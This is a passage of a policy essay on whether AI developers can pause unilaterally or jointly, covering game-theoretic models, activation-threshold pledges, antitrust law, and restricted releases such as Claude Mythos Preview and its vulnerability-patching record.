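| One rival, independent risks | 8.8% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Three rivals at 5% each, independent risks | 17.7% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| One rival, and the leader's model causes a catastrophe only where the rival's would anyway | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With three rivals, a much smaller change in each undoes the benefit. In the last row, the pause has no benefit because the leader's model adds nothing to the danger, which is the case assumed in the marginal-risk argument. In the first row, the leader's unsafeguarded model adds 3.8 percentage points to the rival's 5%, and pausing removes about three-quarters of that.

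The type of harm determines which row is closest to the truth. If a rival has already released a model that will guide a novice through making a weapon, a second model with the same weakness adds little danger, since the novice needs only one. With loss of control, each model is a separate source of danger, because a rival's carelessness with its own system doesn't make the leader's system any less likely to escape oversight. These risks aren't fully independent, since developers use similar training methods and their models may share a flaw. But a developer has a much better excuse for matching a rival's weak misuse filters than for matching the rival's weak control of its own models.

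Showing that a pause had backfired would require evidence that it made a rival more dangerous. The rival might have moved up a training run or a release, cut its tests short, or gained customers from the paused developer and spent the revenue on faster development. Outsiders would struggle to establish any of this, because companies keep their original schedules secret and because the incident that prompts one developer to pause may alarm the others too.

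A leader that slows down might also relieve some of the pressure on its competitors to take risks. Alaga and Schuett recount that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google became less cautious because another company had moved fast. This is only one example, but it is more evidence than Anthropic offered for the opposite effect in the passages that Felstead quotes.

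### How much a lead is worth

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to slow down alone: "burning a lead", where a developer pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, so nobody overtakes it, and "dropping out of the race", where it pauses even though it will fall behind. If a safeguard takes four months to build and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can finish it with two months to spare. The rival never takes the lead, which removes the main reason to expect the pause to backfire. If the rival is only one month behind, the same pause puts the leader three months behind.

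These figures overstate what the leader loses by pausing if the rival has been learning from the leader's released models, because the rival then has less to copy during the pause. They understate the loss if staff and customers leave and don't come back. Leads are also hard to measure from outside. A developer that races to build a lead it can later use up by pausing may provoke others to race too, leaving everyone with less time.

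Developers can pause for longer without losing their lead if their closest rivals pause too. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, cites an estimate by Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, that Chinese models are about six months behind Western ones. Suppose the leading American developer is only six weeks ahead of its closest American rival. It could pause alone for six weeks before that rival caught up, but if all the American developers paused together, they could stop for about six months before a Chinese developer caught up. Even a developer willing to pause alone therefore has good reason to want others to join it.

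Dropping out can still be right, even though it doesn't stop the developers that remain. Carlsmith's possible reasons include refusing to cause a catastrophe oneself even if someone else will, slightly reducing the pressure on others, and following the policy the developer hopes everyone in its position would follow. A developer that drops out could also put more resources into safety research and publish the results, though it would no longer be working on the most capable models.

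A developer therefore has a strong case for pausing alone while it has a lead, and a weaker one once that lead is gone. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead follows this logic.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

By July 2026, the common view was that no developer could slow down alone without losing too much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

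Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model for competition between AI developers. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, like hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together.

His example has two countries, but it applies equally to two companies. One side believes there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. Which game this is also depends on how bad each side thinks it would be for the other to win. The table uses illustrative values. A future led by one's own side is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0. The value of a future in which neither rushed is halfway between the values of futures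 led by one's own side and by the rival. If both rush, each is equally likely to win.

| What the two sides do | Value if a rival-led future is worth 0.5 | Value if a rival-led future is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| One's own side rushes, the rival goes slowly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One's own side goes slowly, the rival rushes | 0.2 | 0 |

The middle column is a stag hunt. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly is better (0.675 against 0.5), and if the rival rushes, rushing is better (0.35 against 0.2). The right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is better whatever the rival does. With these risks, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of a rival-led future falls to about 0.11, which means each side must see the other's victory as almost as bad as extinction. That is easier to imagine of two hostile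 governments than of two companies in San Francisco, unless the companies care mainly about profit.

The game also depends on how much a slowdown reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose that going slowly reduced it only to 40%, because researchers learned little in the extra time. Going slowly together would then be worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing ahead of a slow rival, and even the middle column would be a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true whenever the remaining risk is above about a third. Developers therefore have more reason to keep to a joint pause if they have a good plan for using the time.

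In a stag hunt, a conditional promise can work without punishment, since each side wants to keep it once the other has slowed down. But each side must first be confident enough that the other will slow down. With the values in the middle column, going slowly is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 46%. Verification helps by raising a developer's estimate of that chance. Public insistence that rivals will never cooperate lowers it, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

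In a prisoner's dilemma, a side gains by rushing even when it knows its rival will go slowly. Breaking the promise must therefore carry a penalty larger than that gain, which is 0.05 in the right-hand column. The penalty could be a fine, a legal sanction or the prospect that the other side will start racing again.

Some developers may not fit either game. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if everyone else kept to it. A conditional promise gives such a developer no reason to slow down.

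A joint slowdown also delays the benefits of AI, and Carlsmith gives a rough test of when this is worth it. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks well-coordinated researchers could easily achieve this reduction for a few years. Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today, was less willing to delay, generally favouring a few years at most.

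Carlsmith worries more that, in practice, an international slowdown could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it, give ground to authoritarian governments, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Partly for these reasons, instead of a single long pause, he prefers a system that checks each new level of capability and can approve the next one.

### What models of AI races add

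A game played once leaves out how the gap between competitors changes over time. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that many earlier models, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's (2016), are static and have a known end. In such a model, competitors can't respond to a broken promise by going back to racing.

Their own model follows two states over many periods. Each state builds up knowledge, but discoveries arrive at random, so neither knows when the race will end. Some new technologies turn out to harm both sides. The first state to develop transformative AI gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss. In each period, the leader can share some of its discoveries, and the laggard can agree to stay out of the most dangerous research in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provides help with civilian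 nuclear technology to states that have given up nuclear weapons.

Stafford and Trager find that, when the rewards for winning are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that has nearly caught up has little reason to accept because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader has little reason to offer anything to a laggard too far behind to be a threat.

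They also explain why the leader can't simply pay the laggard to stay out. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to compete, so the leader will stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. This can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

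A long lead makes it safer for a developer to pause alone, but it can also make a joint agreement harder to reach, because the leader has less to fear from its rivals. The best time to negotiate may therefore be before anyone is far ahead.

The model is a weak guide to the details of a real agreement. It assumes that both states know what a unit of research is worth, without addressing how anyone would measure that, and it omits investment in safety. Sharing discoveries could spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, and two companies that traded technical results for a promise not to compete would risk an antitrust case.

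### How matching escape clauses ratchet downwards

The previous section described clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. If several companies have such a clause, one careless release can lower standards across the industry.

Suppose that developers A, B and C have good safeguards, and each of their models carries a 1% risk. Developer D releases a similar model with poor safeguards and a 5% risk. A then invokes its clause and loosens its safeguards, which raises its risk to 4%. A is still more careful than D. B and C do the same, and afterwards D improves. If the risks are independent, the total risk changes as follows.

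| Stage | Total risk |
|---|---|
| D releases its careless model | 7.8% |
| A loosens its safeguards | 10.6% |
| B follows | 13.3% |
| C follows | 16.0% |
| D improves to 1%, but A, B and C don't restore their safeguards | 12.4% |
| A, B and C also return to 1% | 3.9% |

Each company adds less than three percentage points and can truthfully say it is still more careful than D, but together they double the risk. After D improves, the others have no duty to restore their safeguards, so the next careless release would start the process again from a lower standard.

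OpenAI's policy offers some protection against this, because it lets the company loosen its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In the example above, an honest assessment would probably keep OpenAI from loosening them, as an extra 2.8 points is a meaningful increase. But if OpenAI believed that its model could do only the harm that D's model could already do, it would estimate the increase at close to zero and go ahead. The estimate depends on how much the risks overlap. Nobody can measure that overlap well, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overstate it.

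The way the clauses are written could allow the ratchet, but it hasn't been established as a pattern. Google took the first step when it accepted more risk after ChatGPT's release, but that was before these clauses existed. A simple fix would be to have each loosening expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the company could show that the competitor was still careless.

### Joint pledges and activation thresholds

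In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. If five developers each made this promise, they could all keep it by slowing down together or by not slowing down at all. Both outcomes are stable, and the promise gives no developer a reason to move from one to the other.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

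An activation threshold deals with this by making the duty depend on how many developers have signed instead of whether others have slowed down. For example, a pledge might require its signatories to start slowing down 30 days after four of the five developers have signed. A developer can sign without slowing down first, and the first three give up little by signing. Once the fourth signs, the duty applies to every signatory, and none can use waiting for the others as an excuse.

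The number of developers required to sign greatly affects whether an agreement takes effect. If each of five developers has an 80% chance of signing, independently of the rest, the chance that all five sign is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least four sign is about 74%, and the chance that at least three sign is about 94%. A rule that requires everyone to sign gives each developer a veto, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does for every state on a fixed list.

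A lower threshold leaves more developers outside the agreement. Suppose that four developers would each carry a 4% risk without a slowdown and 1% with one, while a fifth carries 5% and refuses to sign. If the four slow down, the total risk falls from 19.3% to 8.7%. The fifth developer's risk would have to rise above 16% to cancel that benefit, compared with 7.9% if only one of the four had slowed down. The fifth would also gain more customers when four competitors slow down than when one does, so its risk might rise further. Even so, the four can achieve most of the possible reduction without the fifth.

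Suppose a pledge to slow down takes effect once four of five developers sign. This can go wrong if the developer that hasn't signed is the most advanced or the most careless. The pledge could require that the four include the two developers with the most computing power, but then either of those two could block it. Once three developers have signed, each of the other two may also delay, hoping the other will sign. A deadline after which the offer lapses makes waiting riskier.

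### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme

An activation threshold settles who is bound, but developers must also agree on what makes them stop. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, they stop when a test finds a dangerous capability. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside assessors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
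3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar" models or say how dangerous a capability has to be. This matters because a broad definition could stop most of the industry, while a narrow one might stop only a single model.

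They describe four versions of the scheme, with different ways of making developers comply.

| Version | Who tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when work resumes | Alaga and Schuett's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Public pressure | Each developer | Acceptable only until something better exists |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with financial penalties | The developers together | Better, but they doubt developers would sign |
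| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor | Close to the best mix of useful and achievable |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The law, with fines | A regulator | The eventual goal |

Courts often can't force a company to do what it agreed to in a contract, so a developer could pay the penalty and continue. The law mostly avoids this weakness. A fixed contractual penalty might be small compared with the gain from several months alone at the frontier, which is why Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

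Developers could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might trigger a pause to stop its competitors from advancing, and one that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up. Open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make both harder. Developers might also keep improving their algorithms during the pause, then combine these improvements in one dangerously large jump when it ends.

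In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people were overestimating the risk of China catching up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit Chinese companies' access to chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The last expectation now looks wrong. Chinese developers are only months behind, so a long pause by American companies would probably need Chinese participation, though a short one might not.

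### Ideas for a charter in 2026

The 2026 proposals concern the pace of AI research more than single failed tests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the joint step in Amodei's September plan could include capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would need specified safety certifications before further development or release. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve other AI systems.

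Another idea was a Pacing Charter, which the US president would ask the leading American developers to sign in an emergency. The voluntary charter would list what the signatories would not do and how they would prove it to each other and to the government. Its limits would take effect shortly before full recursive self-improvement. The outline doesn't specify which companies must sign for the charter to be meaningful or how anyone would know that the limits had begun to apply, and without those details the charter would have the same defect as "I will if you will".

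The LessWrong post proposes a gentler approach, in which developers lengthen the gap between their frontier releases in steps. The first delay might be two weeks, with each later one two weeks longer, up to a ceiling such as 12 weeks. After six releases, a developer would have waited 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 42 weeks. If one developer broke the agreement, the others could shorten the gap again.

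This plan suits a stag hunt between wary players because each risks little at any one step and release dates are public. But it covers only public releases, so it would give outside testers more time without doing much to slow recursive self-improvement.

### The antitrust obstacle

All these schemes except a legal requirement and a purely voluntary pause involve some form of agreement between competitors. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts will not consider a justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one.

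Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Felstead applies these rules to Alaga and Schuett's four versions. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because each company decides for itself. A pausing agreement carries the highest risk. The mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. If a statute required the pause, the problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Firm commitments, notification and penalties make a joint pause effective, but they also prove that an agreement exists.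 Developers therefore face little legal risk from the kind of pause that Anthropic considers least useful, and more from the kind most likely to work.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three responded in agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for its own reasons and object only to a joint decision. Alaga and Schuett had suggested that developers could avoid antitrust trouble by making separate commitments without discussing them. If the plaintiffs succeed, developers could face legal risk even for making public promises in response to one another's.

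Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets a similar rule, which can also apply to companies that agree to do too little for safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond the legal requirements on emissions. Developers that agreed on a common safety standard would have to leave each other free to exceed it.

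### Is an exemption necessary?

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed that companies needed a waiver to talk. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. At least for discussions and shared research, this weakens Just Security's claim that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't collaborate on safety.

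Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was also suspicious of companies that asked for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

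Antitrust specialists mostly want official guidance. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and one said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. ProMarket notes that the department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the letters don't rule out later enforcement. There has been no general guidance since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

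Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different kinds of cooperation. Developers can probably share information about attacks, test each other's models and host outside evaluators under existing law, and guidance could reassure them of that. An agreement to slow down is much closer to being illegal. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a legitimate collaboration. He may be right, but a developer that relied on this argument would risk having to defend it in court. Guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages.

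In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce listed security risks, including some from AI that improves itself. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

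The bill is narrower than the "broad exemption" that AI companies were seeking by October (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). It would cover a pledge with an activation threshold, as long as the signatories gave notice before the duty took effect. Their hardest task would be proving their purpose, because a pause that reduces risk can also protect the leader's market position. The bill would keep the notices secret, so the public would have to rely on the companies to disclose what they had agreed. The case for such a law is stronger than most of the specialists allow when it comes to an agreed slowdown rather than shared safety work, because guidance alone would leave the companies exposed to the kind of lawsuit that subscribers have already filed.

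## Can a release wait until society is prepared?

A developer that keeps training can still hold back a finished model while the people it might harm prepare for it. OpenAI did this with a text generator in 2019, and Anthropic did so in April 2026 with a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Neither company waited until society was ready. OpenAI went ahead with its release after it saw little misuse. Anthropic widened access once it judged its own safeguards good enough, although by then open-source developers had fixed only a small share of the flaws it had reported to them. Holding a model back gives people time to prepare, but a few months is enough for only some defences.

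### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in convincing prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it chose a staged release. It first published only a version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

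OpenAI used the intervals to study the risk with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Releasing the full model therefore added little to what was already public. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original protected less than it had in February.

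The defences were incomplete. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

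OpenAI had promised to revisit its decision after six months, but had not said what evidence would lead it to release the full model. The staged release still produced useful research, with little downside for anyone. It is weak evidence about how staging would work for more dangerous models, because GPT-2 turned out to do little harm and nobody can tell whether the delay helped.

### The adaptation period

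An adaptation period is the time between the first model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach an ability usually needs a lot of money and computing power, but as methods improve and chips get cheaper, many others become able to do the same. Toner argues that stopping this spread for good would take increasingly intrusive control over who may use computing power, and that governments should use the delay to prepare instead.

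*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) divides society's preparations into measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, the threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, a software update might block the intrusion, and backups might allow the hospital to restore its records.

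The period effectively ends when someone offers the ability without safeguards. This is most likely to happen through open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models comparable to its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. Both estimates can be right, because an average lag may understate how long others need to match an unusually large advance, or to match it in one particular skill.

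A defender can finish in time only if getting access, finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes takes less time than the adaptation period. If that period lasted four months from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first partners would have until about 7 August. A partner that joined on 2 June would have just over nine weeks. If it found a flaw in someone else's software that day and allowed the customary 90 days for a fix, the adaptation period would end more than three weeks before the fix was due.

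### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill with code, not from Anthropic training it specifically for hacking, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weaknesses. *Introducing Project Glasswing*, which Zemlin (2026) wrote for the Linux Foundation, said that models of this generation often chained several flaws into a more serious attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), gave the model's skill at security tasks as the reason for restricting it to Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) summarised the purpose of the restriction as giving the whole software industry time to prepare.

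Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

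Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. This work went more slowly because someone had to reproduce each flaw, check how serious it was, and write a report before a maintainer could start fixing it. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

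Anthropic restricted the model to let others prepare, but it made general release depend on its own safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic said when it first previewed the model that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. It did not require any particular share of flaws to be fixed. On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. At the time, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release required.

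One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it had tested these safeguards internally and with outside attackers, and that they would at first also divert some legitimate requests.

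The two statements can be reconciled. Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it may have decided to release with safeguards that were strong but imprecise. But an outsider could not have predicted this from the earlier announcement, and Anthropic both set the condition and decided it had met it.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. The order gave no details, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government believed it had learned of a bypass method. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction about two weeks later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic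 to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The government's approval is not public evidence that the safeguards were strong enough.

The full cyber abilities stayed restricted. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them, according to its programme page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By late November, vetted defenders and life scientists could apply to use the successor described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public release in June therefore did not end defenders' head start, if the safeguards on the public version worked.

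### GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its policy. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get the model within days of the first customers, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. This resembled OpenAI's earlier practice, which Axios describes as giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

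OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. It did not specify what had to happen first, so outsiders cannot judge from the plan alone whether OpenAI widened access too early. The advantage of the arrangement is that most users don't have to wait for a solution to a security problem that has little to do with their work. As with Fable 5, the drawback is that the public model still has the dangerous ability and only the safeguards stop people from using it.

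### How fast maintainers fixed the flaws

The best measure of defenders' progress is Anthropic's public count of the open-source flaws it has reported. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97, according to a message by the software engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the patched share at roughly 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 disclosed flaws in 680 projects, of which 629, or about 12%, had been patched.

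The share doubled, but the number of flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic disclosed about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure in May. Many reports were recent, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason explains less by November, when every flaw disclosed by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those early flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

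The other reasons still matter, and some of the reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an independent check. A maintainer may also reasonably decide not to fix a real flaw in code that an attacker can't reach. The backlog therefore overstates the danger, but it would have to overstate it greatly for the maintainers to be keeping pace.

Companies that fix their own code can work much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the weekly rate in the open-source programme. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but these companies also had paid staff and did not need to persuade a volunteer to act. Users still have to install each patch, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many have.

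One of security expert Bruce Schneier's main objections was the low number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also called the programme a public relations success, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust claims it would not document. If other models were already as good, defenders had less of a head start than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but says they are worse than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

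Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about evidence. It publishes the details of a flaw once the period for fixing it confidentially ends. For flaws that are still secret, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details, so that others can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Outsiders can't tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious or even real, so they must still wait for the details.

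### Who gets the head start

A restricted release gives an advantage to those the developer selects. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest companies, several of which compete with smaller firms that had no access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, it had invited about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number.

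The best reply is that people can benefit from a repair without access to the model. When a partner fixes an operating system or a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the partner's competitors. This justifies starting with the companies whose software is most widely used. But starting there doesn't help a water utility whose weakness is an old control system or a bad configuration that no vendor will fix. Such organizations need staff and money as well as access, and most of the sectors where they are common joined only in June.

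Access to a model for defence can also depend on nationality. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5, it began with a set of American organisations. A foreign hospital using the same software as an American one could still benefit from shared patches, but could not use the model to check its own systems.

Concentrating the search for flaws creates another risk. Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws in November, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Anyone who stole the details would have a list of places to attack. Wider access wouldn't remove this danger, since more organisations would then hold such lists. The danger is still a reason to limit how far discovery gets ahead of repair.

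### Could readiness be a condition?

A developer could set a numerical condition for release instead of vaguely hoping that society will be ready. Suppose Anthropic had promised in April not to release a public version until maintainers had patched 80% of the flaws reported at least 90 days earlier. By the count above, the known patch rate for the oldest reports was at most 39% in early November. The public would still have been waiting nearly seven months after the announcement, well beyond a four-month adaptation period.

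The number would also give Anthropic an incentive to report fewer flaws, or only ones that are easy to fix, because it could then reach 80% sooner. A better condition would cover a fixed list of the most widely used software, count only flaws that an independent firm had confirmed as serious, and include how many users had installed the patches. A developer could meet such a condition with help from the companies involved, although none of them would be bound to act by its date.

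The wait would also need a limit. If a competitor releases the same ability without safeguards, a safeguarded model adds little risk, and withholding it mostly deprives defenders of a useful tool. The developer could therefore promise to wait until defenders reach the target or someone else makes the ability freely available, whichever comes first. In the second case, it should keep its safeguards, since they may stop people who would not go to the trouble of running another model.

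Defences differ greatly in how well they fit into such a period.

| Defence | Time needed | Does it fit into four months? |
|---|---|---|
| A patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | Two weeks on average, by Anthropic's May figures | Yes |
| Confidential repair under the usual disclosure rules | 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch is available | Yes, if the search starts early |
| All open-source flaws awaiting a known patch in November | Nearly four years at the rate since May | No |
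| Disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure | Years | No |
| A new drug's passage through American or European regulators | Typically seven to eight years | No |

The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so little can be inferred from it about the ones still waiting. The last row comes from Amodei, who expects that serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks and thinks faster approval could help with biodefence. A software patch can reach millions of machines within days, while a new vaccine or respirator has to be manufactured and delivered. A developer that waited for full readiness against biological weapons would wait far longer than any lead it is likely to have. It would therefore have to rely mostly on its own safeguards, and society would need to start preparing before the dangerous model existed.

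### Investing in resilience early

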